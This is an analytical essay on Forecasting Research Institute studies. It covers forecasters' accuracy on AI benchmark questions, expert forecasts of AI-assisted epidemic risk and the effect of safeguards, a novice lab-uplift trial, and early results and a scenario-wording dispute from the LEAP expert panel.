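Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two rules that require no judgment: predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On a question about a nuclear attack by 2024, for example, predicting no change means answering "no", which scores slightly better than a forecast of 2% if no attack happens.

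This result is embarrassing for the forecasters, but it depends heavily on the mix of questions. In October 2022, a "no change" forecast for MATH would have been about 50%, which would have been badly wrong. A government can apply the simple rules itself at no cost. It needs forecasters for the cases when a trend breaks, and a set of questions with few breaks can't show much about whether forecasters can predict them.

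The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. On a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the field and being ahead of 84% of it. The medians showed weak signs of being more accurate than assuming no change, but no sign of being more accurate than extrapolating trends.

Taking a median helps when people's errors point in different directions. If the true value is 10 and three people say 4, 11 and 19, they are off by 6, 1 and 9, but their median is off by only 1. If they say 4, 5 and 6, the median is off by 5, and adding more people like them won't help. The AI forecasts had this second problem, since both groups leaned towards slow progress. Nobody can detect this from the median before the question resolves, because a panel that shares a mistake looks the same as a panel that is right.

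### How much the AI results favour the experts

It is tempting to turn the AI results into a verdict on which group better understood AI progress. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one view gave to an outcome divided by the probability that a rival view gave it. With several independent outcomes, the ratios multiply. Here that gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

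If each group had treated the four outcomes as independent, the experts would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. An observer who began with no preference between the groups would therefore favour the experts by about 65 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

The calculation is wrong, mostly because the outcomes were not independent. Much of the progress on all four came from better general-purpose language models. By June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU without any special training for it, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH. Anyone who learned that progress on one benchmark had been faster than expected should have raised their forecasts for the others.

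Suppose, as an extreme case, that language models either improve quickly and all four results happen, or improve slowly and none does. An expert gives fast improvement a 30% chance and a superforecaster gives it 10%, so they assign those same probabilities to each of the four results. If the results happen, multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1 in the expert's favour. But the two disagreed only about how likely fast improvement was, so the correct ratio is 3 to 1.

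The real outcomes were only partly linked. Writing Olympiad proofs takes abilities that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test, so the gold medal added some information beyond the MMLU score. The right ratio is probably well above 3 and well below 65, but calculating it would require knowing how each forecaster thought the results were connected. FRI would have had to ask for joint forecasts, such as the chance of Olympiad gold given a high score on MATH.

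Group figures cause a further problem because a group's members hold different beliefs. Suppose half of a group gives each of the four results a 20% chance and the other half gives each no chance. The group's average is 10% for each result, and multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of all four. But multiplying each person's own forecasts gives 1 in 625 for the first half and zero for the second, which averages to 1 in 1,250, eight times the first answer. Some superforecasters may well have expected faster progress than some of the experts did, and the group averages would not show this.

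The choice of questions also biases the calculation. All four results were higher than forecasters expected, so whichever group made higher forecasts was bound to win. The 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, and a fair comparison would multiply by their ratios too.

Even a sound ratio would apply only to the speed of AI progress, not its danger. Someone can correctly predict high test scores and still be wrong about whether capable systems will kill people. The groups still disagreed about extinction when FRI had them assume AGI by 2070, so most of that disagreement would remain even if the superforecasters conceded that AI was moving faster than they had thought.

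### Accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk

FRI had hoped near-term accuracy would help show whose forecasts for 2100 deserved more trust. It sorted participants into four equal groups, from least to most accurate on the resolved questions, and compared each group's median estimates of risk by 2100. It also calculated correlations between accuracy and the estimates for various risks. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that more accurate participants had little tendency to give higher or lower estimates than the others, and none was statistically significant.

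This means that forecasters' accuracy doesn't support either low or high estimates of AI risk. It also weakens the case for lower estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 results, where the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates. The people who best predicted real events did not give lower estimates, so predicting colleagues' answers and predicting events may be different skills. That matters for reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' answers in order to encourage accurate forecasts of events.

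Because the accuracy scores don't correlate with the estimates, they don't help to choose between the high and low ones. This doesn't show that the high and low estimates are equally good, and they can't both be right.

It also does not prove that accuracy and risk beliefs are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the threshold is higher here because many participants dropped out before the end. Noise in the accuracy scores also makes a real relationship harder to detect. If half of the variation in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which would not be significant.

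A more basic problem with the comparison is that most of the resolved questions had little to do with the reasoning behind a forecast of extinction. Someone's error on the price of hydrogen is poor evidence about their judgment of AI. The four AI questions are more relevant, but they mostly measure one belief, about how fast language models would improve. People who expected fast progress would score well on them and might also worry more about AI, without being any better at judging the danger.

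### What resolves in 2030

Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Those on AI include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system, US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in the labour force in OECD countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The economic questions may be the most useful, because they test whether high benchmark scores lead to changes outside the laboratory. Participants also forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2030, but scores on both benchmarks are already close to the maximum, so there is little left to learn from those forecasts.

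The climate questions cover global surface temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and further forecasts of hydrogen costs and direct air capture. Other questions cover nuclear weapons causing significant casualties and international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such health emergencies by 2030. FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk from those who don't. The 2025 data allowed this comparison only for forecasts two or three years ahead.

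The most direct AI question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%. If he affirms it by then, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, which both groups thought much more likely, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

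## The 2025 forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk

The 2022 tournament mostly produced estimates of how likely various disasters were, not of how much a new technology or law would change those odds. In July 2025 FRI published a study in which experts estimated such changes for the risk that someone would cause an epidemic with help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experts thought that certain AI abilities would raise the risk about fivefold, and that safeguards could remove most of a similar increase.

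### Participants and the main forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions by 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity, and eight only in laboratory biology. Most had a doctorate.

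The participants had strong credentials, but only about 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts FRI invited completed the survey. FRI had told them it would take between 5 and 15 hours, and people who already worried about AI and epidemics may have been more willing to spend that time.

FRI asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. FRI then described 13 abilities that language models might have and asked for the probability again for each one, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown it. The experts' median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other assumptions raised the median by about as much.

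The annual risk rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the expected toll rises from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500.

The factor of five compares two medians, so it may not match any individual expert's view. If three experts start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and only the first changes their estimate, to 1.5%, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5% even though two of the three saw no extra risk. Such an extreme case is unlikely with 46 experts, but the medians alone still don't show that most experts expected a fivefold increase.

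### The virology test

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. It has 322 questions, some with images, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning in the sciences. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts. Justen (2025) also found, in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, that o3 scored twice as high as the experts on the questions without images.

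FRI set a higher bar than the average virologist: a model had to match the best of five teams of virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen only after 2030. But when FRI and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, ran the comparison, they found that o3 had reached the bar by April 2025. TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025, so the forecasts were out of date within months. FRI thought that models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

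As on the tournament's AI benchmarks, both superforecasters and experts had expected slower progress.

### What the safeguards would do

For the questions about safeguards, participants first had to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. They then estimated the risk again with two kinds of measures in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes these measures.

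One measure would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and to protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can download them can try to train the restrictions away. Under the other measure, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

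With both measures, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68% of the risk in that scenario. AI had raised the forecast risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, so the safeguards would remove about 89% of the increase. TIME's article gave the 0.4% and the 1.5% from the virology test but left out the 1.25%, which makes the reduction look larger than the experts forecast.

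The 0.4% forecast is for all the measures together, so a government that can require screening but has no power over AI companies can't use it to estimate the effect of screening alone.

### The case for conditional forecasts

An estimate that the annual risk is 0.3% can help an official judge how worried to be, but not decide what to do. Two advisers could agree on that estimate but disagree about whether screening would remove most of the risk or be useless. The conditional forecasts show such disagreements, and each is about a measure that a legislature could pass or a company could adopt.

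Officials can also use the forecasts to make a rough estimate of the rules' benefits. In the 50% scenario, a reduction of 0.85 points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. If an official thinks the scenario has a one in ten chance of happening, the expected benefit is at least 85 deaths prevented a year, which the official can compare with the cost of the rules. The true figure could be much higher, because 100,000 deaths is the minimum for the events being forecast. GovAI's 2025 report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that certain AI abilities might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, resulting in 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Luca Righetti wrote that report and also worked on FRI's study, so its estimates are not independent support for FRI's.

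A third advantage is that officials can decide in advance what evidence would lead them to act. For example, a government could commit to mandatory screening once models pass a stated test. The risk is that models pass the test before people think the question is urgent, as happened with most participants and the virology test.

There is no public evidence that an agency or commission has based a decision on the study. FRI's chief executive has said that its work on AI and biological risk affected important decisions, but that FRI can't share many of the details because they are confidential. Others have proposed similar measures, though this doesn't show that FRI's forecasts influenced them. Harvard's Belfer Center, for instance, has published a proposal for universal screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders above a minimum length, with checks on customers.

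### Objections to the numbers

The probabilities are very small, and the tournament's experiment with answer formats showed that such estimates can vary greatly with the format, at least among the public. Events will not settle which forecast is right either. Someone who considered 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely to be the correct risk for 2028, and then saw the year pass without such an event, should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 49.7%.

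According to TIME, the researchers replied that even if readers distrust the exact numbers, the results point in a worrying direction. This is a weak defence, because hardly anyone would expect better AI virology skills to make epidemics less likely, and policy depends on the size of the effect. A better reply is that the ratios between forecasts can be right even when the forecasts themselves are wrong. If every forecast were ten times too high, the safeguards would still cut the risk by 68%. However, they would prevent only a tenth as many deaths, so the cost-benefit calculation would no longer hold.

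Another objection is that a condition changes what else is likely to be true. Someone told to imagine an AI that beats top virologists may picture a system that is also better at planning, persuasion and much else, and raise their estimate of the risk for those reasons. The experts gave a slightly higher risk for a test score (1.5%) than for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus (1.25%), even though the second would be a far bigger change. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities.

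This problem affects the safeguard questions less because they specify what AI can do before introducing the measures. Forecasters then have less reason to treat a strict law as a sign that AI has become more dangerous.

An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the test must think that a pass by early 2026 has at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. On learning that o3 had passed, that expert should switch to 1.5% only if the news carries no other information. An early pass might also mean that the test was easier, or less closely tied to real danger, than the expert had assumed.

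TIME wrote that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier, presenting the conditional forecast as one about the present. FRI told the magazine that it planned to survey the experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would.

### From test scores to laboratory work

The most serious objection is that answering questions about laboratory work differs from helping someone do it. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told TIME that AI could make the necessary expertise accessible to "many, many more people". Safety specialists have long seen troubleshooting as a major obstacle for would-be attackers. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

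A randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested the link directly. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete tasks that model steps in producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models with their safety filters off. The three core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

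The trial had nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest benefit, but there are signs of one. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Large gains therefore look unlikely for novices using the models available that summer. The trial does not show how much newer models would help, or how much people with laboratory training would gain.

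Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of people completing the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
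| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both measures, the reverse of the result on the tournament's AI questions. The samples were small, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists' main error was to expect novices to do well even without AI. Their median forecasts imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. Since the models did not raise it at all, the virologists were arguably closer on the relative effect of AI. In percentage points, the two groups expected similar gains, 10 for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters.

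The same survey asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%, and half of the forecasters gave answers between 0.005% and 1%. The median was this low although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier and FRI had widened the event to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The sample was different from the first study's, so this is not the promised second survey. Still, if forecasters in general had treated the test as the first panel's answers implied, the median should have been nearer 1.5%.

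Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed, though the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers too, which may have contributed.

FRI also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results. If 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the first study's 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. A laboratory trial is a slower and more expensive trigger for policy than a test score, but it measures the danger much more directly. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with language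 models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

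## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: design and first results

FRI's earlier studies were mostly one-off projects. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to run the panel for at least three years. It released the first results on 10 November 2025, after three waves of questions. The experts expected AI to spread quickly through work, science and daily life, though more slowly than the heads of the leading AI companies predicted. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts.

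The panel consisted of these groups, according to Murphy and colleagues:

| Group | People | Where FRI found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Lists of the most-cited AI authors and of top-rated conference papers |
| Industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and technical staff at well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Authors and conference speakers on AI, and an existing panel of leading US economists |
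| Policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at think tanks |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment Inc. |
| General public | about 1,400 | People who had taken part in earlier FRI studies |

### How FRI chose the experts

FRI wanted "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", who are not necessarily the people who know most about AI. A legislator might well call a think-tank researcher who has never trained a model. Policy specialists are the largest group of experts on the panel, but FRI gives each of the four fields equal weight in its published figures to keep the policy group from dominating.

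For the policy group, FRI listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and invited five randomly chosen researchers from each. It later invited more researchers from the organisations with few replies. It also invited people on TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. Invitees could recommend others, and FRI asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. That request should have made it harder for one like-minded circle to fill the panel.

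FRI's lists for the four fields eventually held about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy specialists and 3.5% for industry staff. The panel's other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations, TIME's lists and similar routes.

Of the people who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those FRI invited, and 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18%. FRI weights the answers to adjust for these differences. An answer from someone with ties to effective altruism counts roughly half as much as it otherwise would, and an answer from someone at a top laboratory counts about twice as much. The weights also account for age, experience, gender, education and continent.

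The adjustment made little difference. The typical forecast did not change, and the largest change in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations. This eases the concern that people involved in effective altruism skew the results, which arose because many of the XPT's experts had attended the movement's meetups. But weighting can't correct for differences within a category, such as any difference in views between laboratory employees who make time for a monthly survey and their colleagues who don't.

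### Changes from the 2022 tournament

The XPT let participants choose which questions to answer, so a few of its results on AI came from only five AI experts. LEAP's panelists must answer all or nearly all of the five or six questions in each wave. They can skip a question if they have inside information, as the XPT participant who already knew GPT-4's score had.

LEAP panelists also answer alone, without teams or debate, and give written reasons. Murphy and colleagues explain that debate did not generally settle disagreements in the XPT. Leaving it out keeps the workload manageable for busy people. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. For the median expert, that is about eight minutes per question, including writing the reasons, so the answers are considered opinions rather than the result of research.

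LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. LEAP has to keep its participants for years, longer than the XPT, which lost 51% of its experts over about four months.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. These fees don't depend on accuracy, but FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations. It removed two experts and 35 members of the public who had rushed through the surveys and written almost nothing.

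FRI plans to repeat some questions every year, which will show whether the same people change their minds as evidence comes in. Other questions resolve within months, and Murphy and colleagues hope to use them to learn whether knowledge of the field or general forecasting skill matters more for predicting AI. They say the answer has "significant implications for weighing different sources of expertise in technology policy decisions".

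### What the experts expected

The table shows the experts' median forecasts from the first three waves. A dash means that FRI did not ask about that year.

| Outcome | Starting level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | – |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | – |
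| US adults using AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide, per year | $130 billion | $260 billion | – |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics | 19% | 75% | – |
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | – | 20% | 60% |

Even the more cautious experts expected large changes. A quarter of the experts put AI's share of electricity in 2030 at 5% or less, still up to five times FRI's estimate for 2024. The median expert saw a three-in-four chance that AI would assist with more than 9% of work hours.

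FRI gives panelists background data with each question, which may have influenced some answers. For electricity, it showed them an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030, and official projections for all data centres that ranged from 4.6% to 12% for various years. The experts' median of 7% falls in the middle of that range. They may have considered the projections and agreed with them, or simply picked a number near them. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background makes forecasts less independent, which weakens the case for combining them.

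FRI gave panelists the wrong starting level for work hours. It told them that generative AI assisted with about 2% of work hours, based on an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is therefore nine times the level panelists saw, but only a little over four times the revised one. Panelists who made their forecasts by multiplying the starting level would presumably have given higher ones if they had seen the correct figure.

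The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems selected by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and a quarter giving 81% or more.

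Many of the optimists relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and that current AI seemed better at applying known techniques than at inventing the new ideas these problems need. Some also thought the early dates were nearly impossible because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. But FRI's rules don't require a prize, only a credible report from the institute that someone has found a solution, and agreement among a majority of five mathematicians that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Some forecasters may therefore have given low forecasts because they were answering a stricter question than the one FRI asked.

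The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, but according to Todd, models had already reached 94% by September 2026.

FRI also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale from the writer Nate Silver. Its levels run from a "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century, like electricity or the car, and a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, like the Industrial Revolution. FRI will never score these answers because it considers the question inherently subjective. They are useful mainly for comparing groups and for seeing whether opinion shifts. FRI put the question to the panel again in 2026, as its *Experts and Superforecasters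 Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

### Company leaders and the public

FRI compared these forecasts with public statements by the heads of AI companies. It cited the predictions of near-human or superhuman AI within a few years, as well as two statements about jobs. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August, when someone wrote online that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk of xAI replied that the estimates were "about right".

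The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if growth continued at the recent rate. A quarter of the experts expected the number to fall by at least 4%.

The forecast does not directly contradict Amodei. FRI used six occupations, including lawyers, architects and software developers, to measure white-collar work, whereas Amodei meant unemployment across the whole economy. FRI also asked how many jobs there would be, not how many AI would create or destroy, which it left to its later study of economic effects. The comparison with Musk is much clearer, because no plausible reading of the panel's answers is consistent with all jobs disappearing by 2030.

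Murphy and colleagues concede that they cannot compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. They present the panel as free of the financial interests that might affect what company leaders say in public, but that doesn't make its forecasts accurate. Experts in the XPT had underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark scores also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations in LEAP's fourth wave.

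The public generally expected less progress than the experts. FRI compared the groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected less progress on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no significant difference on the rest. The median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. For the best FrontierMath score, the public's median forecast was 50% and the experts' was 75%. The public also gave AI a 43% chance of being at least a technology of the century, 20 percentage points lower than the experts did.

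FRI counts each date and each percentile as a separate forecast, so the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and the percentages make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The typical expert and the typical member of the public also differed only modestly. If a random expert were paired with a random member of the public, the expert would forecast faster progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

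To check whether careless answers explained the gap, FRI took the 832 public participants for whom it had earlier forecasting records and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. Neither half consistently expected more progress. The public sample is still unusual, since it consists largely of people who had worked hard on previous FRI projects. Weighting it to match the US population by age, income and party does not correct for their unusual interest in forecasting.

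### Agreement between groups, disagreement within them

Experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. In a random pairing of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert would predict faster progress about 55% of the time.

There were some large exceptions. Superforecasters expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drug discovery, expecting drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

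In the XPT, the two groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause a catastrophe or extinction. The first three waves of LEAP included no questions about either, so they don't show that the groups have settled that dispute. The groups had already agreed on many questions about the near future in 2022. LEAP's results suggest that a government asking about investment, electricity or the use of AI at work will get similar answers from both.

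The four groups of experts also made similar forecasts. FRI compared every pair of groups on each of the 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company employees are enthusiastic. But each group had only about 60 to 100 people per wave, so the survey could easily have missed moderate differences.

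The experts disagreed a great deal as individuals. In their written reasons, one said there was wide agreement that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the most rapid of FRI's scenarios "unhinged". To measure this disagreement, FRI used the percentiles that each expert gave to estimate a full range of outcomes for that person, then combined the ranges. The variance of the combined forecast, a measure of its spread, has two parts:

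total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's variance is 5², or 25. Their central forecasts are each 5 points from the average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. The total variance is 50, half from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

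LEAP's experts were very close to this example. Across the questions that allowed the calculation, 49% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. The exact split depends on the curves that FRI fitted to each person's three percentiles, especially for extreme outcomes. Still, an official who consults a single expert will miss about half of the spread in expert opinion, even if that expert fully describes their own uncertainty. Choosing an economist instead of a computer scientist will not help much, because the differences between experts do not match their fields.

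### The three scenarios

One question in the first wave attracted more criticism than all the others. FRI wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, which included these abilities:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
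| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Do housework and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

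The scenarios cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay.

FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for progress up to the end of 2030. It will survey the panel that December to settle the question. The experts' average answers were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The public's average for "rapid" was 26%, one of the few cases where it expected more progress than the experts did.

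In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that FRI had not asked for a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then explained the error in detail. The paper's main text presented the figure as the probability that progress would be rapid, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". FRI had asked for the share of panelists who would choose it.

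For example, a forecaster might be 60% sure that every panelist will pick "rapid" and 40% sure that none will. The forecaster can't express this belief as a single share of the panel. An answer of 60% would mean a divided panel, which the forecaster is certain will not happen, while an answer of 100% would give the most likely result but omit the 40% chance that no one picks "rapid".

The best answer then depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the size of the error, the forecaster should say 100%. If it is the square of the error, which is FRI's rule for single estimates of this kind, the forecaster should say 60%.

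Under the squared-error rule, the best answer is the expected share,

s = pa + (1 − p)b,

where p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it if it didn't. The answer is sure to equal p only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, so that a is 100% and b is zero. Otherwise, an answer of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

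| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Would choose it if progress isn't rapid (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

Even this calculation assumes that panelists answered the question as FRI wrote it. The blogger doubted that they had, because the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. If even the paper treated the share as a probability, other panelists probably did too. The 23% may then be an average of answers to different questions, which correcting the paper's wording can't fix.

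FRI defended the question by arguing that experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A direct forecast of rapid progress would then be impossible to score, but FRI can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that the panel's collective judgment is worth forecasting separately from any one person's. He gave the example of an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but whose prediction of what his peers will say could still be informative. He added that the paper's five main findings each had several pieces of supporting evidence and that the criticism had no large effect on them.

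Karger was right about the five findings, and titotal agreed that the mistake did not invalidate the rest of the paper. Karger's argument about Bob is less convincing. It explains why FRI might want a forecast of the panel's vote, but not how a reader could work out anyone's view of AI from that forecast. Titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then what share of the panel would agree if progress turned out to be rapid. FRI could then score some of the answers and still learn what the experts believed.

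Bouchard's main objection was that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. An optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley thought such robots were about a decade away. Bouchard gave the whole slow scenario less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening by 2030. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress, and calling this much progress "slow" might have led them to raise their expectations.

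FRI had told panelists to choose the best overall match, so a world with poor robots, or with less overall progress than the slow scenario describes, would still count as "slow". One of the paper's authors said that some people took the opposite view from Bouchard and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The authors had tried a version that described AI's current abilities, but a longer survey can also make answers worse. These replies explain how to choose an option, but the labels could still have affected the answers. To test that, FRI would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios.

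The objection now looks stronger for robots than for software. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that public models could complete half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The slow scenario required AI to complete about half of 8-hour freelance jobs.

FRI accepted that it should have described the scenarios as the best match among three. By early December 2025, it had also corrected the three passages in the paper that treated the shares as probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario, and it words the figure for the slow scenario the same way.

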